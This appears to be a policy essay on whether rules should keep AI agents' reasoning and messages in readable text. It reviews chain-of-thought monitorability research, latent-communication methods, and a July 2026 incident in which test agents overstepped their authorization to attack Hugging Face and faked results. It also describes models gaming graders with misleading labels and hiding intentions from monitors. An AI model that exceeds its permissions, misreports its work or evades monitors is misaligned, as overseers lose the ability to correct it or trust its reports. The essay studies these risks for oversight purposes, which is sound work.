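OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which reached its first customers in September 2026, brought opaque recurrence into a leading commercial model, and no rule prevented this. Arike revisited the issue in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, posted the day after the news broke.

The parallelism argument is still sound, but it doesn't apply to Astra, whose recurrence runs through the layers and not from token to token. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) explains that looping at one position creates no dependence on other positions, so chips can still process a whole passage at once during training. Recurrence across positions creates a chain of dependent steps as long as the passage.

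Looping still takes computation, and *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) finds that the amount needed for training rises roughly in line with the number of loops. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, gives the example of Nanbeige 4.2, a small open model that runs its 22 layers twice. This gives it the depth of a 44-layer model without the extra memory, but takes almost twice the computation of a single pass. Its developers found that further passes brought almost no further benefit and made training much more expensive. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. That is hard to reconcile with Raschka's account, in which looping mainly saves memory.

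Developers also can't get the benefit just by looping a finished model. *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models*, from the small firm Digisensus, describes repeating the middle layers of two open models without retraining them. None of the dozens of settings tested improved scores on a broad knowledge test by more than chance.

This supports Arike's argument about the time cost of sequential steps, at least for now. He guesses that Astra uses only three or four loops. His claim that nobody had made such designs work at scale no longer holds for looping, but it may still hold for models that carry a state from token to token.

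The commercial value of readable reasoning limited the change but did not prevent it. OpenAI's researchers say they restricted the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. But Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* quotes the model's system card, in which OpenAI reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". Looping may not be the only cause, since more capable models tend to write less down anyway. Astra still writes out its reasoning on hard problems, as the local-optimum argument predicts, but it writes less. Arike's arguments mostly concern a complete switch to another medium and barely address a gradual loss in which models keep using text but put less of their thinking into it.

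Astra is a much weaker test of whether agents will keep writing to each other in text, because its loops operate inside a single model. Arike suggests that the growth of post-training may explain why developers have adopted looping now. He also asks whether the recent growth in training agents together contributed, since some people expect teams of agents to communicate more easily in neuralese. But he finds it hard to see why looped transformers in particular would help with that.

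## The case for a rule that keeps agent messages readable

OpenAI's researchers tried to keep Astra's reasoning legible, but its monitorability still fell. A rule would aim to prevent similar declines, both in messages between agents and in private reasoning. Its supporters argue that readable text gives overseers a chance to stop harmful plans, and that a developer acting alone may be unable to keep communication readable.

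### What overseers can do with text

A monitor here is a program that reads what a model writes and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer one or ask someone to review it. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, stress that an overseer who reads a worrying intention can intervene before the model acts on it. If the overseer could see only actions, they would find out that an agent had deleted a database too late to prevent it.

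Models often state such plans openly. Korbak and colleagues' examples include "Let's hack", "Let's sabotage" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reading a model's chain of thought worked far better than checking only its actions and final answers. The comparison covered private reasoning, so it doesn't measure how much an overseer would gain from reading messages between agents.

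The reader can be another AI system, even one less capable than the writer. A developer may not trust a powerful new model to report on itself, but may trust an older, weaker model that it has tested for longer to read the new model's messages. The weaker model can follow the stronger one's English, much as a person can follow a proof they couldn't have found, because both models learned from the same kind of writing. That shared training doesn't help it read another model's hidden vectors.

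### A benefit that came by luck

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk about the paper, Korbak recalls that ten years earlier researchers expected agents to come from networks that reasoned in vectors. Overseers would have had to judge such agents by their behaviour alone. He says "we were lucky" that developers ended up with models that learned human language first and then reasoned in it before acting.

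A monitor can use a model's written reasoning for two reasons, which Korbak and colleagues call necessity and propensity. Necessity means that transformers are limited in how long they can reason internally, so they have to write out the intermediate steps of hard tasks. Propensity is their tendency to write out their thinking even on easier tasks, and it is the weaker protection because it can change. Korbak says in his talk that models often fail when told to keep information out of their chain of thought, but newer models may be better at it. Eadicicco (2026), in *What happens if AI agents start speaking their own language?*, reports that OpenAI found Astra could control its chain of thought better than older models and accomplish more without one.

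Frankness also depends on training. Developers reward a reasoning model mainly for its final answer and don't grade its reasoning, so training puts little pressure on the model to make its reasoning look innocent.

Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor models' reasoning fragile because several ordinary decisions could end it. Longer training that rewards only results may let the reasoning text drift from normal English. A developer that rewards short or inoffensive reasoning may get text that no longer reflects how the model reaches its answers. Even training only the final answers can affect the reasoning, since many of the same weights produce both. Developers could also adopt an architecture built for latent reasoning, which Korbak considers "probably most worrying".

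A new architecture is also harder to reverse than drift in a model's writing. If the writing becomes less monitorable during training, the developer can go back to an earlier saved version. But the developer has to choose the architecture before training starts, and changing it means training another model. That is a reason to settle on a rule before developers face the choice.

Korbak and colleagues ask developers to design tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the documents that accompany new models) and weigh them when deciding what to train or release. They suggest that a company explain in the system card any decision to release a model without monitorable reasoning. They would let a developer accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a much better-behaved model, and they warn that firm commitments to preserve chains of thought in their current form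 could hinder such improvements. A binding rule would go further than these recommendations.

### Plans that span many messages

A group of agents can carry out a plan that no single message reveals. Suppose three agents maintain a shop's website. One asks which files the nightly tests skip. Another answers, "The payments folder." The third writes, "Put the change there." Each message looks harmless, but anyone who reads all three can see that the group is about to get an untested change past its overseers. If the agents sent vectors instead of text, the overseers might see only the change.

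Messages are also the group's memory. When an agent uses up its computing budget, the others keep only what it has passed on, so a project too long for any one agent has to be carried on through messages. The transformer's design does not force these messages into text, so their readability depends on what the developer allows. A rule therefore matters more for messages than for reasoning.

However, an agent's messages may be less trustworthy than its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues trust chains of thought partly because developers don't train them to look good. A message to another agent is an output, and developers do train outputs to look helpful and harmless. If they trained messages between agents this way, a rule requiring text would keep the messages readable, but overseers couldn't fully trust them.

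### What the Hugging Face records showed

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the supporters' best example, because investigators had both the agents' messages and their private reasoning. OpenAI was testing how well agents could exploit specified flaws in software and had intended to keep them isolated from one another. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers 7 to 13 July, when about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

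The episode would have been hard to understand from the agents' actions alone. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, they had worked out how to get the correct answers to their tasks, yet they spent days trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Their reasoning shows that they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so they could simply have submitted the answers.

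The attack grew out of this search for information about the scorer. METR had AI assistants study the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The assistants tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. An agent could have several motives. METR did not inspect these tags in detail. Agents often wrote that the attack went beyond their assignment. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

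The messages showed how the agents divided the work. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. It had taken over research notes from an earlier agent that had the same task and a smaller budget. When an experiment was likely to ruin a participant's own task, agents also recruited others that were near the end of their budgets. An investigator reading one transcript at a time could easily have missed these chains of instruction.

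The investigators needed the agents' transcripts as well as their messages. The messages were so terse that the investigators first took "PHASEONE", part of the leading agent's name, for a stage of a joint project. They corrected the mistake after OpenAI gave them a fuller set of about 1,300 transcripts, which let them trace virtually any message to the agent that wrote it. To test how complete the set was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant message traffic.

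Vectors would have made this much harder, partly because the investigators couldn't use the main model. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted after the incident. The investigators could still read its words without it. To interpret its vectors, they would probably have needed the model itself or a translator trained beforehand.

Even with readable records, the investigation was hard. At 20 seconds each, the roughly 63,000 messages that were not files would take one person 350 hours to read, and many of the transcripts run to millions of tokens. The investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved, and could not rule out that it had misled them. At least 96 transcripts also contained faked results, where an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. Those the investigators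 found were small, obvious tests, and the agents seemed uninterested in altering their chains of thought.

The records are stronger evidence that readable text helps after an incident than that it prevents one. The agents were writing about their plans well before they carried them out. One agent's reasoning from 26 June, almost two weeks before the main exchange began, describes other agents setting up a shared bulletin board. At about 9:40 a.m. on 10 July, an agent began looking for working Hugging Face logins, and it soon posted some for the others. The first successful intrusion came at about 4:40 the next morning, so a program that searched the messages for another company's logins would have had most of a day to raise the alarm. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, so its findings do not show whether anyone was monitoring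 the messages.

Chris Painter, who helps lead METR, told Eadicicco that he worries models may come to track their steps in a language of their own. An investigator would then look around, he said, and "it'll all just be numbers everywhere". He added that agents that are harder to monitor have more opportunity to do things people don't intend. Painter was talking about chains of thought, but unreadable messages between agents would cause a similar problem. Investigators might still learn which agents had been in contact and when, but not what one had asked another to do.

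A rule that keeps agent messages readable would leave some of METR's questions unanswered. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigations of incidents like the Hugging Face one to establish how an agent's reasoning developed, whether it tried to deceive people and whether several copies of a model colluded. Readable messages help most with the question of collusion, but private reasoning is usually more informative about deception and motive.

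Even readable text may be hard to oversee. Mark Riedl, a professor of artificial intelligence at Georgia Tech, told Eadicicco that following the logs of many agents could feel like listening to a thousand people talking aloud. AI assistants can help overseers follow the logs, as they did in July, but then the overseers have to trust the assistants.

### Why a developer may not hold back alone

Supporters of a rule argue that developers may not keep agent messages readable voluntarily, even if readable messages are useful, because competition can lead each company to give them up even when every company would prefer to keep them.

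Suppose two companies run teams of agents that can communicate in text or in vectors. If both companies use the same method, neither gains a lead, so both would prefer text, which lets them see what their agents are doing. But a company that expects its rival to use text can get ahead by switching to vectors, and one that expects its rival to switch has to switch too or fall behind. So both switch and lose the ability to read their agents' messages, without either gaining a lead.

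*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* treats this as a collective-action problem, in which each party's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, by one of its co-authors, explains that no company wants to be the only one with readable reasoning if that makes its models less efficient. Both works concern private reasoning, but the same incentives apply to messages between agents if latent messages improve efficiency enough.

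The problem goes away if using text puts developers at little disadvantage, or if a developer benefits enough from readable logs to accept the disadvantage. The size of that disadvantage is disputed. The benefit to the developer may be too small because much of the harm from a rogue team of agents can fall on others. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI therefore had its own reasons to want good records, but it would not necessarily consider all the harm to Hugging Face when choosing how its agents communicate.

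Restraint is even harder because companies can't see what their rivals' agents send each other inside a data centre. A company willing to keep its agents' messages readable as long as its rivals did the same might still switch to neuralese because it suspects that they already have.

### Who should act

Most existing proposals ask developers to act. Besides the requests from Korbak and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) urges companies to make monitorability a key measure in decisions about development and deployment. Redwood Research wants companies to test whether their models can communicate with each other in ways that are hard to monitor, and to let outside experts review the results. Its proposal is one of the few that explicitly cover messages between agents.

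*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* asks developers to give outsiders access to chains of thought and publish four indicators: how natural the language is, how faithfully it reflects the model's reasoning, how well a monitor detects problems, and how much the chain of thought helps the monitor. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four. Disclosure is a weaker demand than a rule, but it could reduce the secrecy problem, since companies would know more about what their rivals were doing. The paper argues for disclosure partly on the grounds that it makes coordination easier.

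Delaney and colleagues also discuss governments, which could require readable reasoning in sufficiently advanced models or buy only from companies that provide it. A law binds a company's domestic rivals too, so none of them has to hold back alone. Foreign rivals are harder to bind, so the report considers international agreements.

Protocol designers, who write the shared formats that agents from different companies use, could require text by giving messages no field for hidden vectors. This rule would be fairly easy to adopt because companies already have reasons to use text with one another, but it would not cover messages between agents within a single company.

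Korbak says that most policy interventions on chains of thought involve complex trade-offs. The only two ideas he sees without significant downsides are developing measures of monitorability and using them in decisions about training and deployment. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* also reaches no firm conclusion on a temporary rule. Such a rule could give people a few more years of insight into how AI systems think. But if it then collapsed, companies might rush to apply huge amounts of computing power to the designs it had held back, and capabilities could jump dangerously fast.

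## The view that a readable-text rule protects too little

Sceptics of a rule mostly accept that overseers learn something from what agents write, but they doubt that requiring words would preserve much of that benefit. A model can leave the important part out of its text, and the text can become less informative even if it is still written in words. A rule that later collapsed might also leave people worse off than having no rule.

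### What readable text can leave out

Experiments show that a model's chain of thought can omit whatever decided its answer. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* describes two kinds of experiment. In one, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer B. The hint sways the model, but its reasoning gives another justification and never mentions the professor. In the other, researchers insert mistakes into a chain of thought or remove crucial steps. The model sometimes still reaches the right answer, so it can't have depended entirely on the text.

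These tests reveal that something is missing without showing what it is. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool built at Anthropic that gives a rough view of it. The tool translates activations, another name for hidden states, into English. It has two parts, both based on the model under study. The verbalizer takes in one activation and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to reproduce the original numbers. Training makes the following error as small as possible:

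L = the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's description of it, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt to recover h. Leaving something important out of the description makes the reconstruction worse, so training pushes the verbalizer to include it.

This formula doesn't require readable English, so the two parts could invent a code. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on summaries written by another Claude model. After that stage, the reconstructions typically explained 30 to 40% of the variation among activations, and further training raised this to 60 to 80%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the figure only slightly, which suggests that most of the information was in their ordinary meaning. This is a large advance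 on the translator that Andreas and colleagues built in 2017, which could only choose from a list of phrases.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool to check whether a model recognised that it was being tested. This matters because a model may behave better when it suspects a test. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models took more covert actions after researchers removed signs of test awareness from the models' reasoning, and fewer after they added them.

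The Anthropic researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response by Claude Opus 4.6 and had an automated grader check the descriptions for signs that the model recognised a test. The grader flagged a response if even one description showed such signs. Among 50 ordinary coding sessions, it flagged two (4%), both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. On 10 of 16 evaluations, it flagged more than 5% of responses. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

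One of the 16 evaluations tests whether a model will blackmail someone. The model learns that Kyle, an engineer, is having an affair and is about to shut it down. In one response, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but the tool's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Across all the responses to this evaluation, though, the model stated its suspicion more often than the tool detected it. Describing only fifty tokens out of several thousand can easily miss the relevant passage, and even descriptions of tokens right beside a stated suspicion did not mention it.

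Nobody can observe what a model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It rose when they altered the model's activations to make it more likely to expect a test, and fell when they did the reverse. It also fell or stayed level when they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. These checks support using the measure to compare evaluations, but they don't show how often the model suspects a test, because the figure depends on how many tokens the researchers sample.

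Some omissions may conceal deception. In a training exercise, a developer told Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros. The model used one anyway and added a variable called No_macro_used=True. Its text didn't mention a grader, but the tool's descriptions presented the variable as a trick to mislead one. A coding agent that had used a macro could likewise tell a colleague "Finished, no macros used", which would satisfy a rule requiring readable text but be false.

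A supporter of a rule can reply that these hidden thoughts were short. A model can recognise a test or add a misleading label without writing anything down, because neither takes much step-by-step work. The case for monitoring rests on longer reasoning, which Korbak and colleagues argue a transformer has to put into text at some point, although they don't claim that people will always be able to understand that text. An overseer can also compare a false message with the code. The reply becomes weaker as models learn to do more work without writing it down, and the evidence suggests they are learning to.

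### Drift into private vocabulary

The odd wording in o3's reasoning went beyond abbreviation. The Decoder lists "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "watchers" among the words that appeared far more often than expected, often with several meanings. Words whose meaning depends on context are harder to interpret than a fixed code, which a reader could learn from a glossary. According to *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning*, DeepSeek's models sometimes switch to Chinese in the middle of a proof, while the reasoning of Anthropic's and Google's models has stayed largely in plain English. This difference suggests that training choices affect how far the text drifts from plain English.

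A rule that only forbids vectors wouldn't stop this. Developers could correct the wording during training, as OpenAI apparently did after o3, but correcting the content is riskier. The same essay recounts an experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised a model for writing down bad intentions. The model learned to write harmless-sounding reasoning while it continued to cheat.

Even a developer that never trains on the reasoning may encourage concealment. Suppose its staff read the reasoning, notice a plan to deceive users, and adjust the training data until such plans stop appearing. They will fix the problems that show up in the reasoning and leave the others in place. The same could happen with messages between agents if a developer changed the agents' training each time a message revealed a bad plan.

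### What makes reasoning harder to monitor

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on 10 November, examines four influences on monitorability: pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) and training on data that models have generated. The researchers did not measure monitorability directly. They used two stand-ins:

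- **Capability without a chain of thought** is how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. A model that needs to write less gives overseers less to read.
- **Controllability** is how well a model can change its reasoning text on purpose. A model that can do this has a better chance of disguising what it is doing.

| Influence | What the researchers found | Would a rule requiring text prevent it? |
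|---|---|---|
| Better pretraining | Improves reasoning without a chain of thought | No |
| Some architectural changes | Improve reasoning without a chain of thought | Only if the rule also limits architecture |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase controllability | No |
| Model-generated data | Can increase controllability | No |

The researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more capable, but they called the two stand-ins imperfect. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and that in some separate tests, models with more control over their reasoning text were no better at getting past monitors. The study is therefore better evidence that models are becoming able to hide their reasoning than that they are doing so.

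The pretraining result is the most awkward for supporters of a rule. The researchers measured pretraining by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token. OpenAI tracks its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ), for i = 1 to N,

where p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens in the test. A lower score means better predictions. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% to 40% and then to at least 45%.

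Much of the recent improvement came quickly. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, while GPT-6.2 is far ahead of both. Scores depend on the test data and on how software splits text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve could come from how the scores were measured.

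*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, by another blogger, draganover (2026), presents evidence of a strong correlation between models' perplexity and what they can do without written reasoning. If better pretraining causes this ability to grow, developers can't prevent that without giving up one of their main ways to improve models. The correlation alone doesn't show that it does, because newer models differ from older ones in many other ways.

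The evidence on whether models can control their reasoning has changed quickly. OpenAI warned in March 2026 that evaluations might overestimate how safe agents were if agents could reshape their reasoning when they knew someone was monitoring it. At the time, few models could do so. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports results from more than 14,000 tasks that included instructions about the reasoning itself, such as not using the word "chromosome" while working out a genetics question. Success rates ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most models stayed below 10%. GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", noticed that it had used it, and then used it four more times.

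In that study, reinforcement learning reduced controllability more than tenfold, but the November study found that it can increase controllability. These findings can both be true if the effect depends on the kind of training. Either way, newer models have become much better at the task. With reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*.

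This weakness never protected messages between agents as much as it protected reasoning. The models in the March study followed similar instructions about their final outputs in 37.8 to 69.3% of cases. A message to another agent is also an output, so a model that can barely disguise its reasoning may still be able to disguise its messages.

The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information:

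I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C),

where C is the reasoning, Y is the output and H is uncertainty. The value is high when reading the reasoning makes the output much easier to predict. The method doesn't use a monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable through compression, training against a monitor or fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Those were deliberate test cases, so the results don't show whether the method can offset the effect of better pretraining.

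Developers have more options with messages, because messages pass through software on the way to the receiver. The software could have another model paraphrase each message, which would disrupt hidden codes, or hold back any message that a weaker model couldn't follow. Neither measure would reveal something the sender left out. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* suggests similar measures for private reasoning but cautions that none has proved robust.

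### What happens if a rule collapses

Delaney's warning about a sudden jump in capabilities applies to a rule that lasts a few years and then collapses. The more efficiency the rule had held back, the larger the jump would be.

Suppose latent designs would make agents 20% more efficient in each of three years. Without a rule, developers and overseers would deal with one 20% gain at a time. If a rule blocked all three gains and then collapsed, agents would become about 73% more efficient (1.2³ ≈ 1.73) almost at once. Companies would also have more chips by then, so they could run the new designs at a larger scale from the start.

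How sudden the jump would be depends on what the rule covers. If it applies only to released products, companies can perfect latent designs in their laboratories and have them ready when the rule ends. If it also covers large training runs, companies would still have to make the designs work at scale afterward, which would spread out the gains. The jump would also be small if latent designs offered little advantage. Despite the risk, Delaney guesses that readable reasoning is worth trying to preserve.

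A rule with a planned end could reduce this risk. Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they reached a concrete monitoring milestone. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives his example of a milestone, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. He hopes there will eventually be a series of limits, so that developers advance in stages. This approach would also affect pretraining, which a rule about message formats does not. However, it would restrict capability in general, so companies would probably have to give up more.

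### Reading internal states instead

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thinks readable reasoning is too fragile to be a long-term safeguard. If he is right, developers might do better to learn to read internal states directly, which could in principle work whether agents sent words or vectors. Financial Express reports that OpenAI is investigating ways to monitor activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested Anthropic's autoencoders as a translation tool by having AI agents investigate a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. The Decoder reports that agents with the tool identified the underlying cause in just 12% of runs without seeing the training data, though agents that could only talk to the model almost never did.

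The tool is also much better at themes than at details. The Decoder reports an accuracy of about 64% for general topics and 24% for specific quotes or numbers. An overseer reading messages between agents often needs the details. A translation could correctly identify the subject as "tests for the payments folder" but be wrong about whether the sender wanted the tests run or skipped.

Translating the vectors also takes a lot of computation. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so a message of 300 vectors would take about 150,000 tokens to translate. The Anthropic researchers found it impractical to run the tool on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An overseer could sample a few vectors instead, but sampling appears to be one reason the tool missed signs of suspicion in the blackmail evaluation. The tool also needs access to the model's internals,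 so an outside investigator couldn't use it without the developer's help. A model may be unable to put some information into words at all, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into it.

The researchers started the tool's training on summaries of text and measured its mistakes by comparing its descriptions with the passages the model had read. If agents exchanged vectors with no corresponding text, overseers would have much less to check a translation against. So, at least for now, interpretability is better used to supplement readable messages than to replace them.

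### What imperfect text still catches

Monitors can catch a good deal of misbehavior by reading a model's reasoning, even when the text omits part of it. Baker and colleagues studied a model that sometimes cheated on coding tasks, an experiment that *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* also describes. A monitor that saw only the code caught about 60% of the most widespread tricks, while one that also read the reasoning caught 95%. OpenAI's later comparison, covering 13 evaluations in 24 environments, had similar results.

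Both studies predate Astra, and the advantage may be shrinking. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Monitors that see both the model's reasoning and its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. The blogger expects that reasoning text will soon have little value in the cases that matter most.

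These studies concern private reasoning. The best direct evidence on messages is still the Hugging Face attack, but the agents apparently made little effort to deceive a reader, so the attack is weaker evidence of how useful messages would be if agents tried to hide a plan.

Readable text could do harm if overseers took a clean log as proof that nothing was wrong. Companies might then check actions less carefully, which would benefit agents that had learned to write reassuring messages. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI's researchers want developers to combine checks on written reasoning with analysis of models' actions, results and internal processes.

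## How much non-text messages have saved in experiments

Since 2025, researchers have tested several replacements for text messages between agents: hidden vectors, shared caches, mixtures of words and vectors, and invented shorthand. They report savings of roughly 3 to 24 times, but some figures cover the time needed to compose a single message, while others cover everything a team of agents produces. In one case, most of the saving comes from a model's private reasoning.

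### Sending hidden vectors

Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, tested a method called Interlat on two agents, a planner and an actor. Sending a message takes three steps:

1. The planner writes its plan token by token, and software saves the final-layer hidden state behind each token.
2. A small trained network, called an adapter, rescales those vectors.
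3. Software inserts the vectors into the actor's input, where the words of the plan would have gone.

The actor has to learn to use this input. Du and colleagues trained it to minimise

L = L_task + λ_S L_sep + λ_A L_align,

where the two λ terms are weights. L_task penalises wrong outputs. L_sep falls when the actor responds differently to the right message than to a message from another task, which stops it from ignoring the vectors. L_align keeps its responses close to those it would give after reading the plan in English. For about the first 2,000 training steps, the actor treated right and wrong messages alike, and then it quickly learned to tell them apart.

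The main test was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores in which an agent has 20 actions to finish a task. With Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the actor finished 70.5% of familiar kinds of tasks and 65.4% of unfamiliar ones when trained with vector plans, compared with 67.1% and 64.9% when trained with English plans. On unfamiliar tasks, vectors beat English by 6.7 points for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but by only 0.5 points at 7 billion and 0.1 at 8 billion, though three models are too few to establish a trend. On MATH, a set of competition problems, English plans did better overall, 38.4% to 36.9%, and vectors led only on the hardest problems.

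These full-length messages don't save the planner any work, because it still runs one forward pass per token. To save time, Du and colleagues trained another model to produce between 8 and 128 vectors by feeding its hidden state back into itself, without writing any words. Composing a full message took 9.19 seconds, while an eight-vector message took 0.39 seconds from a model without this training and 0.20 seconds from the trained one. The paper's claimed 24-fold speed-up compares the full message with the untrained model's.

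However, the short messages were less useful. With eight vectors from the trained model, the actor finished 66.4% of familiar tasks and 60.5% of unfamiliar ones. An actor that received no message finished about 62% of each. With 128 vectors, the actor finished 62.9% of the unfamiliar tasks, and composing the message took 2.25 seconds, about a quarter of the original time. One version of Interlat was more accurate than English and another was much faster, but none was both on unfamiliar tasks.

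The actor used the information in the vectors. When Du and colleagues replaced them with vectors from another task, its success rate on familiar tasks fell from 70.5% to 61.4%.

### Handing over the cache

An agent that receives hidden vectors still has to run them through all of its layers. A key-value cache already holds results for every layer, so the receiver can skip that work. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, used caches to link a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver, all running on the same model. Their method, LatentMAS, needs no training:

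1. The planner reads the question and then runs up to 80 forward passes without choosing any tokens. After each pass, a matrix W_a converts the final hidden state h into the next input, e = hW_a.
2. Software copies the planner's whole cache, which covers the question and the latent reasoning, in front of the critic's own.
3. The critic and the refiner reason in the same way, and each passes its cache on.
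4. The solver continues from the cache it receives and writes the answer in words.

The matrix comes from tables the model already uses to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token probabilities, so the software computes it only once. Accuracy peaked at around 40 to 80 latent steps and then levelled off or fell.

Zou and colleagues compared LatentMAS with a team of agents in the same four roles that wrote out their reasoning and passed it on. The comparison used open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and nine tests covering mathematics, science, medicine, common sense and programming. On average, LatentMAS produced 70.8% fewer output tokens and ran four times as fast. In a second arrangement, where three specialists reported to a summariser, it produced 83.7% fewer tokens and ran 4.3 times as fast.

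Across the 24 comparisons between four-agent teams on Qwen3 models, accuracy averaged about 1.5 percentage points higher than with text messages. Some individual gains are tiny in absolute terms. With Qwen3-8B, LatentMAS scored 56.7% on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and the text team scored 53.3%, a difference of one problem.

Zou and colleagues also estimate how much text a latent step could replace, using an argument related to the bandwidth calculation in *AI 2027*. They conclude that latent reasoning can be up to 471 times as efficient as text for the 14-billion-parameter model. In practice, the teams ran about four times as fast.

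LatentMAS makes a team much faster than it would be with text, but a single agent was still faster in 21 of the 24 comparisons. The single agent was less accurate in all of them. Liu reports a similar result for Agent Primitives, in which agents share caches inside reusable routines for tasks such as reviewing and voting. These teams used a quarter to a third of the tokens and time of text-based teams, but 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as a single agent.

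Cache-to-Cache, which Fu and colleagues published in 2025, needs more preparation. As Liu describes it, the sender transmits its entire cache, and a small trained network called a fuser blends each layer with the matching layer of the receiver's cache. Liu reports significant accuracy gains but gives no figures, and rates the method's transport cost among the highest in the survey.

Agents can share a cache and still write readable messages. In RelayCaching, the first agent writes its message in ordinary text. The software then gives the second agent the cache the first agent built while writing, and recomputes only the parts that no longer fit, so the second agent doesn't have to process the whole text from the beginning. According to Liu, this reuses more than 80% of the cache and cuts the wait for the second agent's first token by up to 4.7 times. The log still contains the message's text,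 though the cache may carry information that the log doesn't.

Another system, Agent Memory, saves an agent's cache to disk in compressed form so the agent doesn't have to reread its context. Liu reports that this made the first token arrive up to 136 times sooner on small devices. Neither figure includes the time an agent takes to write the rest of its reply.

### Mixing words and vectors

A message can also be partly readable. Mou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyLaT*, let agents put their explanations into vectors and their conclusions into words:

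1. An agent generates six vectors, feeding its hidden state back each time.
2. It then writes a short statement, such as its answer.
3. The other agents receive the vectors and the words, and use both in the next round.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model answers questions twice, once with a written explanation and once with vectors in its place. One part of the training pulls the two versions together just before the answer:

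L_align = (1/L) Σ ‖h_T − h_S‖, summed over the model's L layers,

where h_T is the hidden state after the written explanation and h_S is the hidden state after the vectors. The smaller this difference, the more the vectors do the explanation's job. In the second stage, two agents practise using each other's vectors in conversation.

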